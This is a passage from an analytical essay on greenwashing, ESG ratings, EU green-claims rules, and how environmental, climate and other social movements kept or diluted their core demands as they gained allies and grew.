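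| McGuinn and colleagues, random sample | 2,921 product pages and adverts | An explicit claim that seemed unclear, ambiguous, inaccurate or unverifiable | 23% of pages and adverts |
| McGuinn and colleagues, chosen sample | 150 claims, many already under suspicion | Failure on clarity, accuracy or evidence | 53% of claims |
| European Commission, 2021 | 344 dubious claims on websites | Reason to think the claim false or deceptive | 42% of claims |

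The random sample is the best guide to what an ordinary shopper sees. But its 23 per cent figure depends on quick judgements by people who often had only the page in front of them, so an honest company that put its evidence elsewhere could fail. None of these surveys measures decoupling directly, because the researchers examined claims and seldom checked what happened in the factory.

### Ratings that disagree

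Investors face a similar problem to shoppers, and many pay specialists for ESG ratings to help solve it. These ratings score companies on their environmental and social conduct and on governance, meaning how owners and directors control the company. If the ratings were reliable, a company could gain little from words alone.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that six leading agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, with a range of 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at about 0.99. If scores follow a bell curve, two agencies with a correlation of 0.54 will put about a third of companies on opposite sides of the average, compared with fewer than one in twenty at 0.99.

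To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56 per cent):** Agencies assess the same thing differently. One may judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope (38 per cent):** Agencies look at different things, so that one includes lobbying and another leaves it out.
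- **Weight (6 per cent):** Agencies differ over how much each thing matters.

Agreeing on weights would therefore change very little. An agency that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in the others, a halo effect. Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement between agencies weakens a company's reason to improve, because it can't tell which improvements the market will reward. A chief executive whose pay depends on one rating might raise that score while ignoring problems the agency doesn't examine.

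The main data are old, but the researchers got very similar results for 2017, and agreement remained low in ICMA's *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), a paper from an association of bond-market firms. The interpretation has changed, however. In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro use a theoretical model to show that some disagreement is useful. If one agency specialises in pollution and another in working conditions, their scores will differ, but an investor who reads both learns more than from two agencies that cover everything thinly. In their model, greenwashing does harm by corrupting the information the agencies rely on and by making investors wary of a good score in a single area, which pushes agencies to cover everything.

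That defence works for the 38 per cent that comes from scope, but it is much weaker for the 56 per cent, where agencies look at the same thing and get different answers. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still think the scores carry some information. They oppose a single official rating, which would fix an imperfect measure in place and give companies one target to manipulate.

The choice of rating can also change which companies seem to be greenwashing. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities in 2023. They measured the gap between each company's climate disclosure, as scored by the non-profit CDP, and its emissions relative to its size. The gap was smaller for companies that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental projects. It was larger for members of leading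 share indices and for companies that endorsed a voluntary reporting framework, though few companies had not endorsed it. When the researchers replaced the CDP score with an environmental score from the financial data company LSEG, the result for index members disappeared, but the result for renewable energy remained.

This fits the theory of costly signals, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is believable if it costs too much for a pretender to copy, and replacing a boiler is harder to fake than signing a declaration. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Using renewable power can directly lower the emissions on one side of the gap, so some of the link is probably built into the measure. The researchers also compared 421 versions of their model before choosing one, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

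### What the EU banned and what it abandoned

The EU planned two laws against greenwashing. The first, the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, has applied since 27 September 2026. Clancy and Segal describe its main rules:

- Companies may not call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" without proof, even if the word is part of a brand name.
- They may not call a product climate neutral because they bought carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere.
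- They may not present something the law already requires of every competitor as a special merit.
- They may use a sustainability label only if it comes from a public authority or a recognised certification scheme.
- They may advertise a future environmental target only if they publish a detailed, realistic plan with deadlines and resources, which an independent expert has verified.

Several of these rules correspond closely to TerraChoice's sins of vagueness, irrelevance and false labels. The directive also restricts unfounded claims about how long a product will last or whether customers can repair it.

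The second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have set rules for how companies support specific claims such as "30 per cent less carbon", and required independent verifiers to check the claims before use. The Commission proposed it in March 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the EU institutions had held two rounds of negotiations and planned a third for 23 June 2025. On 20 June the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the third round did not go ahead. Three days after its announcement, the Commission partly reversed itself. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not withdraw Green Claims Directive if micro-enterprises are excluded* reported that it would keep the proposal if the smallest businesses were exempt. The Commission had objected that the law would burden 30 million of them, according to Fashion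 Dive.

The proposal then made no progress for more than a year. On 4 November 2026 the Commission published its work programme for 2027. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew 18 proposals. The Green Claims Directive was one of them. The Austrian chamber of commerce (WKÖ, 2026) welcomed the withdrawal and said the directive would have meant enormous extra work for retailers.

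Critics say this leaves honest companies in an awkward position. Before the first law took effect, Gros (2026) wrote in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would no longer be able to make unfounded claims but would have no clear way to prove true ones. Suppose that making a bottle of detergent causes 2 units of emissions and heating the water to use it causes another 8. One company halves its factory emissions and can truthfully report a cut of 50 per cent in manufacturing or 10 per cent over the product's whole life. A rival develops a detergent that works in cooler water and halves the emissions from heating. Its cut is zero by the first measure and 40 per cent by the second. Without an agreed method, either company can look like the leader, depending on the measure used.

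An agreed method would have been hard to write. *Withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive*, by the EU advisory committee EESC, lists disputes over how to calculate environmental footprints among the reasons the proposal failed. Companies do have some ways to prove a claim. Alfred Beerli, who runs the textile certifier OEKO-TEX, told Clancy that a certificate number and a code the shopper can scan are exactly what brands need. OEKO-TEX sells such certificates, but his argument is reasonable where a good scheme exists. The criticism is stronger for claims that no scheme covers, and for small companies that can't afford one.

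### Why a truthful company might say nothing

The incentive calculation also applies to "greenhushing", in which a company improves its practice but doesn't mention it. Suppose a true claim would earn €1 million and gathering the evidence costs €600,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an authority will wrongly judge the claim misleading, and the penalty is €5 million, the expected penalty is €500,000. That brings the total cost to €1.1 million, so the company stays quiet. If a clear method cut the chance of a mistake to 2 per cent, the total would fall to €700,000 and the claim would be worth making. Larger penalties deter liars, but they also deter honest companies unless authorities seldom make mistakes. The 2020 study gives some reason to worry about such mistakes, because its experts disagreed about very similar claims.

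Companies can have other reasons for silence. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki cite American research from 2015 by Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon, who found companies understating their environmental performance when facing investors who favoured deregulation. Some executives may expect campaigners to examine any company that boasts.

Greenhushing is hard to measure because researchers have to find improvements that companies chose not to publicise. In 2022 South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits, surveyed about 1,200 companies that had made climate commitments, and nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their targets. The survey asked only about intentions, and South Pole has an interest in climate claims. The EU's ban has applied for only about ten weeks, so nobody yet knows how many true claims it has removed along with the false ones.

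A factory that has cut its emissions pollutes less whether or not the company advertises the change, but silence weakens the incentive to make further improvements. Shoppers can't reward a change they don't know about, and competitors feel no pressure to match it. Compulsory reporting to investors would preserve some of that pressure, but the EU has also reduced the number of companies that must report.

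### Whether an empty promise can bind the company that makes it

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, scholars in Denmark, argued in 2013 that people are too quick to condemn companies whose conduct falls short of their words. They called such companies' statements "aspirational talk". In their view, a company that announces an ideal gives its employees and critics something to hold it to, and its managers may change their own expectations by repeating the ideal in public. If critics demand that companies describe only what they already do, companies will set lower aims.

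Meyer and Rowan had similarly written that an organisation that promises reform makes its present arrangements look illegitimate. They also thought that employees who publicly display confidence in their organisation commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. This is only partial support, because employees can make things work without carrying out the policy.

Better evidence comes from the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social rules for financing dams, pipelines and other large projects, which a group of banks launched in 2003. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert reported in 2012 that some banks had signed mainly for their reputation but were later drawn into taking the rules seriously, partly because campaigners kept quoting the principles at them. The researchers relied largely on accounts from people in and around the banks, so they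 could show that commitment grew but not that the projects did less harm.

Public embarrassment can hold a company to an environmental promise only if somebody remembers the promise. In 2025 Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu published a study of 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. They found that 633 companies (61 per cent) met their targets, 88 (8 per cent) missed them, and 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on them. Only three of the 88 failures received any media coverage. The 61 per cent success rate is respectable, though some companies will have picked targets they expected to reach anyway. But companies that abandoned their promises seldom faced consequences, which suggests that public embarrassment is not a reliable way to enforce them.

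Companies can also abandon prominent promises. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030. It reduced the target to 25 per cent in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped the plan and increased its spending on oil and gas. Critics noticed each time, but investors wanted higher returns. Courts are not much better than critics at making companies do what they say. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that the airline KLM had misled customers with adverts about sustainable flying, but it allowed KLM to keep flying and advertising as long as its claims were honest.

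The EU's rule on future targets is partly consistent with the argument for aspirational talk, because a company may still advertise an aim it has not reached. But the company needs a plan that outsiders can check, which gives campaigners more to hold it to than a slogan does. Christensen and his colleagues might reply that a company with a sincere ambition and no plan yet will now keep that ambition to itself. How much is lost depends on how often such companies would have gone on to write a plan, which nobody has measured.

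## How new allies changed what environmental and climate campaigns asked for

Campaigners also change their own ideas, often to win allies. People who care little about a cause may join if it offers something else they want. American environmental groups have recruited this way several times since 1970. The phrase "sustainable development" was loose enough for opposed parties to unite behind it. Climate campaigners in the late 2010s instead added their allies' demands to their own.

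### Four ways to win recruits

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how recruits to peace, neighbourhood and religious movements come to share a movement's frame. It argues that people take part only once their own outlook fits the movement's to some degree. Snow and Benford (2000) repeat the original definition of frame alignment, in which a person's interests and beliefs become "congruent and complementary" with an organisation's goals and ideology.

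A movement can produce that fit in four ways. In frame bridging, it contacts people who already agree with it but have no link to it, for instance by renting a birdwatching magazine's mailing list. In frame amplification, it emphasizes a value people already hold, such as their children's health. Frame transformation requires the most change from recruits, who must come to see something familiar in a new way. A farmer who thinks of a marsh as wasted land might come to see it as flood protection.

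In frame extension, a movement takes up concerns that are incidental to its main aim but matter a great deal to the people it wants to recruit. For example, a group that protects a river might campaign for lower rents in the hope that tenants will join.

Extension leaves the core idea intact at first, since the group still wants a clean river. But if the group now spends half its time on rents, it needs twice as many volunteer hours to do as much for the river. The two aims may also conflict, for example over a plan to build cheap flats on the riverbank. By then many members will have joined because of the rents, so the group can't easily drop the issue.

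### What a resonant message leaves out

A movement can also broaden its appeal by leaving out some of its ideas. In *Resonance and Radicalism*, Ferree (2003) compared feminist arguments for legal abortion in American and German newspapers from 1970 to 1994. She calls an argument resonant if it fits ideas already established in a country's laws and court rulings, and radical if it contradicts them. In 1973 the US Supreme Court based abortion rights on privacy. In 1975 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state must protect the fetus, but also recognised women's social needs.

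Feminists in each country mostly argued in the terms their own country's court used. Among 80 speakers for American feminist groups, 51 per cent appealed to individual rights that apply to everybody and 37 per cent to the rights of women in particular. Among 17 speakers for German groups, the figures were 11 and 81 per cent. The Germans talked about protecting people more than twice as often as the Americans.

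Describing abortion as a private choice made it hard for American campaigners to ask the government for anything except to stay out. A consultant to the main abortion-rights groups said in a 1998 interview that the groups had stopped seeking public funding for abortions, which mattered most to poor women, because they didn't think they could win it. In Germany, the feminists who wanted to remove the stigma from abortion lost out. Women legislators there described abortion as a tragedy, and most defended compulsory counselling as a help to women.

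Part of Ferree's argument is true by definition, because she defines radical ideas as the ones that don't resonate. Her more useful finding is that the idea a movement gives up depends on the country, and that the people who needed it may have little say in the decision. The German sample is tiny, and the percentages partly reflect journalists' choices about whom to quote. But the American campaigners said in interviews that they had adopted the language of "choice" deliberately, knowing what it left out.

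### From Earth Day to Washington offices

On 22 April 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Gaylord Nelson, the Democratic senator who proposed it, recruited a Republican congressman as co-chair, and the United Auto Workers helped pay for it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened that December. Over the next ten years, Congress passed strong laws on air and water pollution, endangered species and toxic waste.

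The Sierra Club, one of the oldest environmental groups, grew from about 100,000 members in 1970 to more than half a million in 1990. The club and its rivals hired lawyers, scientists and lobbyists, partly because new laws let citizens sue polluters and left agencies to write long technical rules. In 2016, The Atlantic's *Environmentalism Was Once a Social-Justice Movement* still described high-level lobbying as a large part of the movement's work.

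Professional staff helped the groups defend what they had won. According to the EPA, combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew to several times its earlier size.

In *Losing Ground* (1995), the journalist Mark Dowie argued that the national environmental groups had become polite Washington insiders who gave up too many demands to keep their access, while most of their members did little beyond sending a cheque. Several of the largest groups endorsed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, for example, though the Sierra Club and Greenpeace opposed it. Dowie put his hopes in local groups fighting waste dumps and factories.

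His charge is stronger on participation than on results. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups most willing to work with business, compromised on the method when it helped to design the market in sulphur pollution permits that Congress created in 1990. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions, which campaigners wanted to cut, have since fallen by more than 90 per cent.

Whether the environmental movement lost its concern for the poor depends on which activists are counted as part of it. Spears argues in *Social Justice Environmentalism* that histories often overlook environmental campaigns by people of colour. In 1970 a California farm workers' union, whose members were mostly Mexican American and Filipino, won contracts that restricted pesticides. In 1990 activists wrote to the ten biggest environmental groups to complain that they employed few people of colour and neglected poor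 communities. For people with that history, adding justice to the environmental programme restored a concern that the national groups had left out.

In *The Death of Environmentalism* (2004), political strategists Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus said that environmental groups had spent 15 years and hundreds of millions of dollars on global warming with very little to show for it. They said the groups had treated it as a pollution problem with technical remedies, such as better fuel economy, and had given most voters no reason to care. Unlike Dowie, who thought the groups had conceded too much, Shellenberger and Nordhaus thought they had asked for something too narrow. They proposed a form of frame extension, a large programme of public investment and jobs that would attract unions and businesses.

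### How the environment became a Democratic issue

During those 15 years environmentalism had also lost most of its Republican support. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, by Jeffrey Heninger, compiles the polling. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. By 1990 the gap had closed, and over 70 per cent of each party said so. Republican support then fell sharply, and on similar Gallup questions the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. In a Pew survey of 17 rich countries that year, the gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country, and seven countries had no significant gap.

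Heninger argues this wasn't inevitable. Ronald Reagan's government supported the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In 1992 the Senate approved the UN climate treaty without recording individual votes. But by then environmentalists and climate scientists were working closely with Democrats, especially Al Gore, and fossil fuel companies were beginning to fund sceptics at conservative think tanks.

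Two badly designed proposals made the division worse. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that also covered nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon. The administration exempted one industry after another and eventually dropped the tax. In December 1997 it agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for developing countries, although the Senate had voted unanimously that summer against any such treaty.

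In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger warns against "mission creep", especially taking on allies' unrelated goals. If 70 per cent of people agree with each of three positions, and their views on each are independent, only 34 per cent agree with all three. In practice, views cluster by party, so more than 34 per cent will agree with all three, but most of them will belong to the same party. Heninger wrote with AI safety campaigners in mind, who have since disagreed among themselves about how broad a coalition to build.

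*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* finds little evidence for the central claim of the work it reviews, that different choices by environmentalists would have kept the issue bipartisan. It offers another explanation, that a clash with fossil fuel companies was unavoidable once climate policy threatened their profits. The ozone treaty fits that account fairly well, since DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals the treaty restricted, expected to sell the substitutes, while no substitute for coal would have suited a coal company as well.

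Heninger also concedes that it is unclear how committed environmental groups were to social justice when the partisan split began. His report is therefore better evidence about the dangers of allying with one party's politicians than about the dangers of adding causes.

### Three results to keep apart

Arguments about allies often confuse how many people support a proposal, the gap in support between the parties, and what the proposal asks for. Suppose voters are split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and 80 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans support a plan to cut emissions. Total support is 65 per cent and the gap is 30 points.

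Campaigners add a housing programme, which raises Democratic support to 92 per cent and leaves Republican support unchanged at 50 per cent. Total support rises to 71 per cent, and the gap between the parties grows to 42 points. If they had added a pause on environmental regulation instead, Democratic support might have fallen to 60 per cent and Republican support risen to 52. The gap would have shrunk to 8 points, but total support would have dropped to 56 per cent.

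A poll can measure support and the gap, but someone has to read the plan to judge whether it still cuts emissions. If campaigners quietly postponed its deadline by 20 years, support and the gap might both stay the same, because few voters would notice.

### Does adding social policy raise support?

In February 2019 the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Edward Markey introduced the Green New Deal, a congressional resolution that combined net-zero emissions with a job guarantee, housing, health care and stronger union rights. *A plan for equitable climate policy in the United States* (Stokes and Mildenberger, 2020) defends this kind of combination on economic as well as political grounds. A price on carbon raises energy bills, and one in three Americans already had trouble paying for electricity, so opponents can present themselves as defenders of the poor. On this view, some of the additions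 help climate policy last, because voters would soon repeal a policy that made them poorer. The argument works well for help with bills and retraining for coal miners, but it is harder to apply to universal health insurance.

Stokes and Mildenberger had tested the idea with Parrish Bergquist in a 2020 study. They used conjoint experiments, in which people judge packages with randomly chosen parts so that researchers can estimate the effect of each part separately. The abstract describes two experiments with 2,476 Americans and 40 policies. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made a climate package more popular, and linking climate to economic and social policy had an especially large effect among people of colour. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, a job guarantee, retraining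 for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs increased support by 6 to 14 percentage points, and none of the economic additions reduced Republican support.

In their own essay, Stokes and Mildenberger go further and say that combining policies expands support "even among Republicans". But Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, describe the same result as a rise in support among Democrats and no change among Republicans, which would widen the gap between the parties.

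Marshall and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in 2021 with 2,521 American adults. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax with the money returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for clean energy and a clean electricity requirement. Four other groups rated the same policies with something added. Answers ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The change in overall support is adjusted for differences between the groups. The liberal and conservative averages exclude people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

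| What people rated | Change in overall support | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policies alone | – | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With a pause on new EPA regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

No addition raised support. Social justice measures, such as reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for firms owned by women or racial minorities, put off conservatives without attracting liberals. The partisan gap was wider with these measures, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The pause on regulations halved the gap, so a campaign that aimed only to reduce partisanship could have counted it as the best result. But it was the least popular addition, because liberals disliked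 it and it didn't attract conservatives.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The redistribution group saw a tax rise on high incomes, monthly cash payments, public health insurance or support for union jobs, and only the support for union jobs closely resembles the additions that did well in the earlier study. The estimate of zero for redistribution has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a small gain is possible. People also judge differently when they compare whole packages than when they rate one proposal. On this evidence, adding jobs to a climate policy is fairly safe and may help, while adding explicit measures on race and gender is riskier.

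### The Green New Deal before and after it became famous

Neither experiment could include months of attacks from opponents. Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, had the luck to survey registered voters just before the proposal became famous and again four months later. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the figures:

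| Share who supported it | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

Democrats' support hardly changed, and in April 96 per cent of liberal and 88 per cent of moderate Democrats were in favour. Republicans who had heard the most about the plan liked it least. Gustafson and colleagues call this a "Fox News effect", and it remained when they controlled for other explanations. Fox viewers may still differ from other Republicans in ways the survey didn't measure. Support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who seldom or never watched the channel, so watching it can't have been the only cause.

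A bigger problem with the before-and-after comparison is that many of the Republicans who supported the Green New Deal in December had approved a much shorter list than the one Democrats introduced in February. In December, 82 per cent of voters had heard nothing about the plan, so the survey described it to them. The description listed clean electricity within ten years, better infrastructure, research and job training, but not a job guarantee, housing or health care. Some Republicans may have changed their minds because the demand had changed, and others because they had learned which party it came from.

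For *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (2022), McConnell asked 1,203 people in the rural American West in early 2021 about a package of climate and social policies, and called it "the Green New Deal" for some of them, chosen at random. The name reduced support by 9.1 percentage points. Telling people about the damage climate change was doing to their region didn't undo the effect. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people contacted took part, so the figure may not hold for rural westerners in general, but the random assignment makes it good evidence that the name itself put people off.

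In *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green varied both the price of a climate policy and the party behind it. Voters mostly followed their party, and raising the price made little difference. KFF's *The Kaiser Family Foundation/Washington Post Climate Change Survey* suggests that cost mattered somewhat more, since people in 2019 liked many of the Green New Deal's goals but opposed the federal spending those goals would probably require. People may find it easier to object to spending in general than to a specific price.

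A long list of demands also makes it easier for opponents to invent new ones. Very few people had read the Green New Deal resolution, so Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?* had to explain that it did not ban hamburgers.

### What happened to the Inflation Reduction Act

The Green New Deal never became law, but parts of its approach did. In 2021 House Democrats passed a huge bill that combined clean energy with child care, housing and paid leave. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, refused to vote for it. Largely because he opposed it, the party had already dropped a plan to reward utilities for switching to clean power and penalise those that didn't.

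The remaining proposals became the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which combined about $370 billion for energy and climate with measures to make medicines and health insurance cheaper. It passed without any Republican votes. Developers of large clean energy projects got five times the tax credit if they met rules on wages and apprenticeships, and more still if they built in coal towns or poor neighbourhoods. To satisfy Senator Joe Manchin, the law also let the government lease land and sea for wind or solar power only if it kept offering areas for oil and gas drilling.

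Linking climate to jobs helped Democrats agree on the largest climate law in American history, passed in 2022. The demand had changed by then, since the law paid companies to build clean energy but set no limit on emissions. Most forecasters still expected it to bring large cuts, so the compromise was more on method than on aim. Wider public support was harder to find. In a *Washington Post* poll a year later, 71 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the law. Stokes and Mildenberger had warned in 2020 that people must be able to see what they gain, and had recommended returning carbon revenue through cheques rather than tax breaks, but the law relied mainly on tax credits.

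Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected the investment it attracted to protect it, because most of the new factories were going to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July, which ended the credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms could claim credits only if construction began within a year or they were running by the end of 2027. Congress also took back unspent grants for environmental justice. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries lasted longer but came with new restrictions.

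In 2024 the research firm Rhodium Group projected that American emissions would be 38 to 56 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035. In September 2025 it lowered the projected reduction to 26 to 35 per cent. The difference also reflects other changes, including the administration's plans to abolish pollution rules.

Heninger's account predicts this outcome quite well, since a climate law that only one party supports is at risk whenever the other party wins. It is less clear that the law's social provisions made it a target. The justice grants were easy for Republicans to cut, but Congress also cut short the tax credit for wind power. A Republican president signed that credit into law in 1992, both parties had renewed it many times, and for most of its history it had nothing to do with housing or race.

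## What has kept core ideas intact while movements grew

Researchers who study co-optation mostly choose movements they already regard as co-opted. Coy and Hedeen, for instance, based their stage model on community mediation, much of which American courts had already taken up. Such studies can show how co-optation happens but not how often growth leads to it.

Studies that start from co-opted movements can overstate the effect of growth, because researchers will mostly have heard of the movements that grew. Suppose that 100 movements grow fast, 100 stay small, and 30 in each group lose their core idea. Growth then makes no difference, but if nine of the ten co-opted movements a researcher picks are large, growth will look like the cause. Other omissions bias the estimate the opposite way. When officials absorb a movement completely, people may forget that it was ever more than a government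 programme, so researchers leave it out.

A fair sample would start from a list of movements drawn up near their founding, before anyone knew which would grow, and would include those that later collapsed. Researchers would record each movement's core claims at the start and check them again after, say, 10 and 20 years, using coders who didn't know how fast the movement had grown. If 30 per cent of slow-growing movements lose their core idea and 50 per cent of fast-growing ones do, a study would need about 90 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Gamson's 53 groups come closest to such a sample because he didn't choose them by outcome, but he recorded what each group won, not how much of its core idea it kept.

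Even a fair sample would leave the causes uncertain. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, attributes the slow progress of research on movements' effects partly to conflicting standards for judging those effects.

The landmine campaign, Black Lives Matter and open-source software seem to have kept their core ideas, at least in part. These cases can suggest what protects an idea. But studying only movements that kept their ideas, like studying only those that lost them, can't show how reliably that protection works.

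### The ban on landmines

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. According to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, they wanted a ban on using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, and more money for clearing mines and helping victims. By late 1997 the campaign had 1,000 member organisations in 60 countries, according to a speech published by RFK Human Rights. Membership grew about 2.7-fold a year on average, so in a typical year more than 60 per cent of members had joined within the past 12 months. But most were existing organisations with staff, and probably needed less teaching than individual recruits.

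Governments put more pressure on the demand for a landmine ban than newcomers to the campaign did. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalls that most governments called the idea utopian. United Nations talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users would not. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, avoided the need for unanimity in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa 14 months later and sign a complete ban. His process fixed the aim first and let governments that disliked it stay away, whereas negotiators at the Rio summit had broadened the text until everyone could accept it.

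At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay before it had to comply with parts of the treaty. Campaigners answered with the slogan "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes", the other governments refused, and the United States never joined. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. It also commits them to clearing mined land, so nearly all of the campaigners' 1992 demand survived.

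The founders had helped their cause by asking for something narrow. The treaty doesn't cover mines that only a vehicle sets off, and the founders left other weapons that kill civilians after a war to later campaigns. One of those campaigns won a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity and one of the six founders, says the landmine treaty inspired that ban. Under the narrow landmine ban, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift.

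Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, reducing its membership to 162. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Clearance continued, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 115,000 mines were destroyed in 2025.

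The five governments had to leave the treaty openly because its ban on mines had no exception for countries with a dangerous neighbour. Their departure left the ban's terms unchanged, whereas an exception for emergencies might have kept all five as members while they laid mines.

A member at war can't complete a withdrawal from the treaty until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced that it had "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada and the UN say the treaty doesn't allow this. If other members came to accept suspension, the ban would gain, without a formal amendment, the wartime exception that its founders refused.

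### Black Lives Matter and its vocabulary

No treaty or central body sets the demands of Black Lives Matter. It began as a hashtag in 2013, after a jury acquitted the man who had shot Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager in Florida, and it grew through waves of protest against police killings. Its activists also argued more broadly that American institutions produce racial inequality even where no individual intends it. If growth had diluted the movement in the simplest way, its name would have spread while its more demanding ideas dropped out.

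In *Black Lives Matter protests shift public discourse*, Dunivin, Yan and colleagues (2022) tracked Google searches for 41 terms, including victims' names, slogans, policies and figures from Black history. Searches for these terms tended to jump together during large protests. In 2014 and 2015 the protests drew attention to victims and slogans but had no clear effect on searches for policies. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, searches for policies rose sharply too.

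To see whether the interest lasted, the researchers compared visits to 35 Wikipedia pages between August and December 2020 with visits in the same months of 2019. Matching the months mattered because students look up many of these subjects in term time. Visits grew most for "Black Lives Matter", "Prison abolition" and "Systemic racism", but fell for "Prison reform", a milder aim. Visits to Martin Luther King's page rose only slightly, while visits to the pages of the more radical Angela Davis and Stokely Carmichael rose a lot.

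This is nearly the opposite of what simple dilution predicts. But page visits measure an idea's reach and are weak evidence of its fidelity. A visit from a student writing an essay on systemic racism counts the same as one from an opponent who wants to mock the idea. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the protests caused the change, and their data stop seven months after the murder. *Attention and counter-framing in the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter* points out that attention activists win quickly can also fade quickly.

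Support for the movement later fell, from 67 per cent of American adults in June 2020 to 52 per cent in early 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Companies mostly took up the parts of the idea that suited them. In 2021 the *Washington Post* counted $49.5 billion that the 50 largest American companies had pledged for racial equality since the murder. More than 90 per cent of it was loans and investments that might earn the companies a profit. About $70 million, or 0.14 per cent, was for groups working on criminal justice.

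The movement also had trouble with its best-known demand. Tweets mentioning "defund police" were about 3,700 times as common in late 2020 as a year earlier. Some who used the slogan wanted to abolish police forces, while others wanted to move part of the police budget to social services. Nobody had the authority to say which was right, so opponents could attack whichever version they preferred. In November 2021, Minneapolis voters rejected a proposal to replace the city's police department.

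### Who decides what "open source" means

Software developers have a body that rules on their central term. The idea it defends began with the American programmer Richard Stallman, who objected in the early 1980s to companies that kept their source code secret. Source code is the text programmers write, and they need it to change a program. Stallman's free software movement demanded four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. He thought it was wrong to deny people these freedoms even if a program with secret code worked better.

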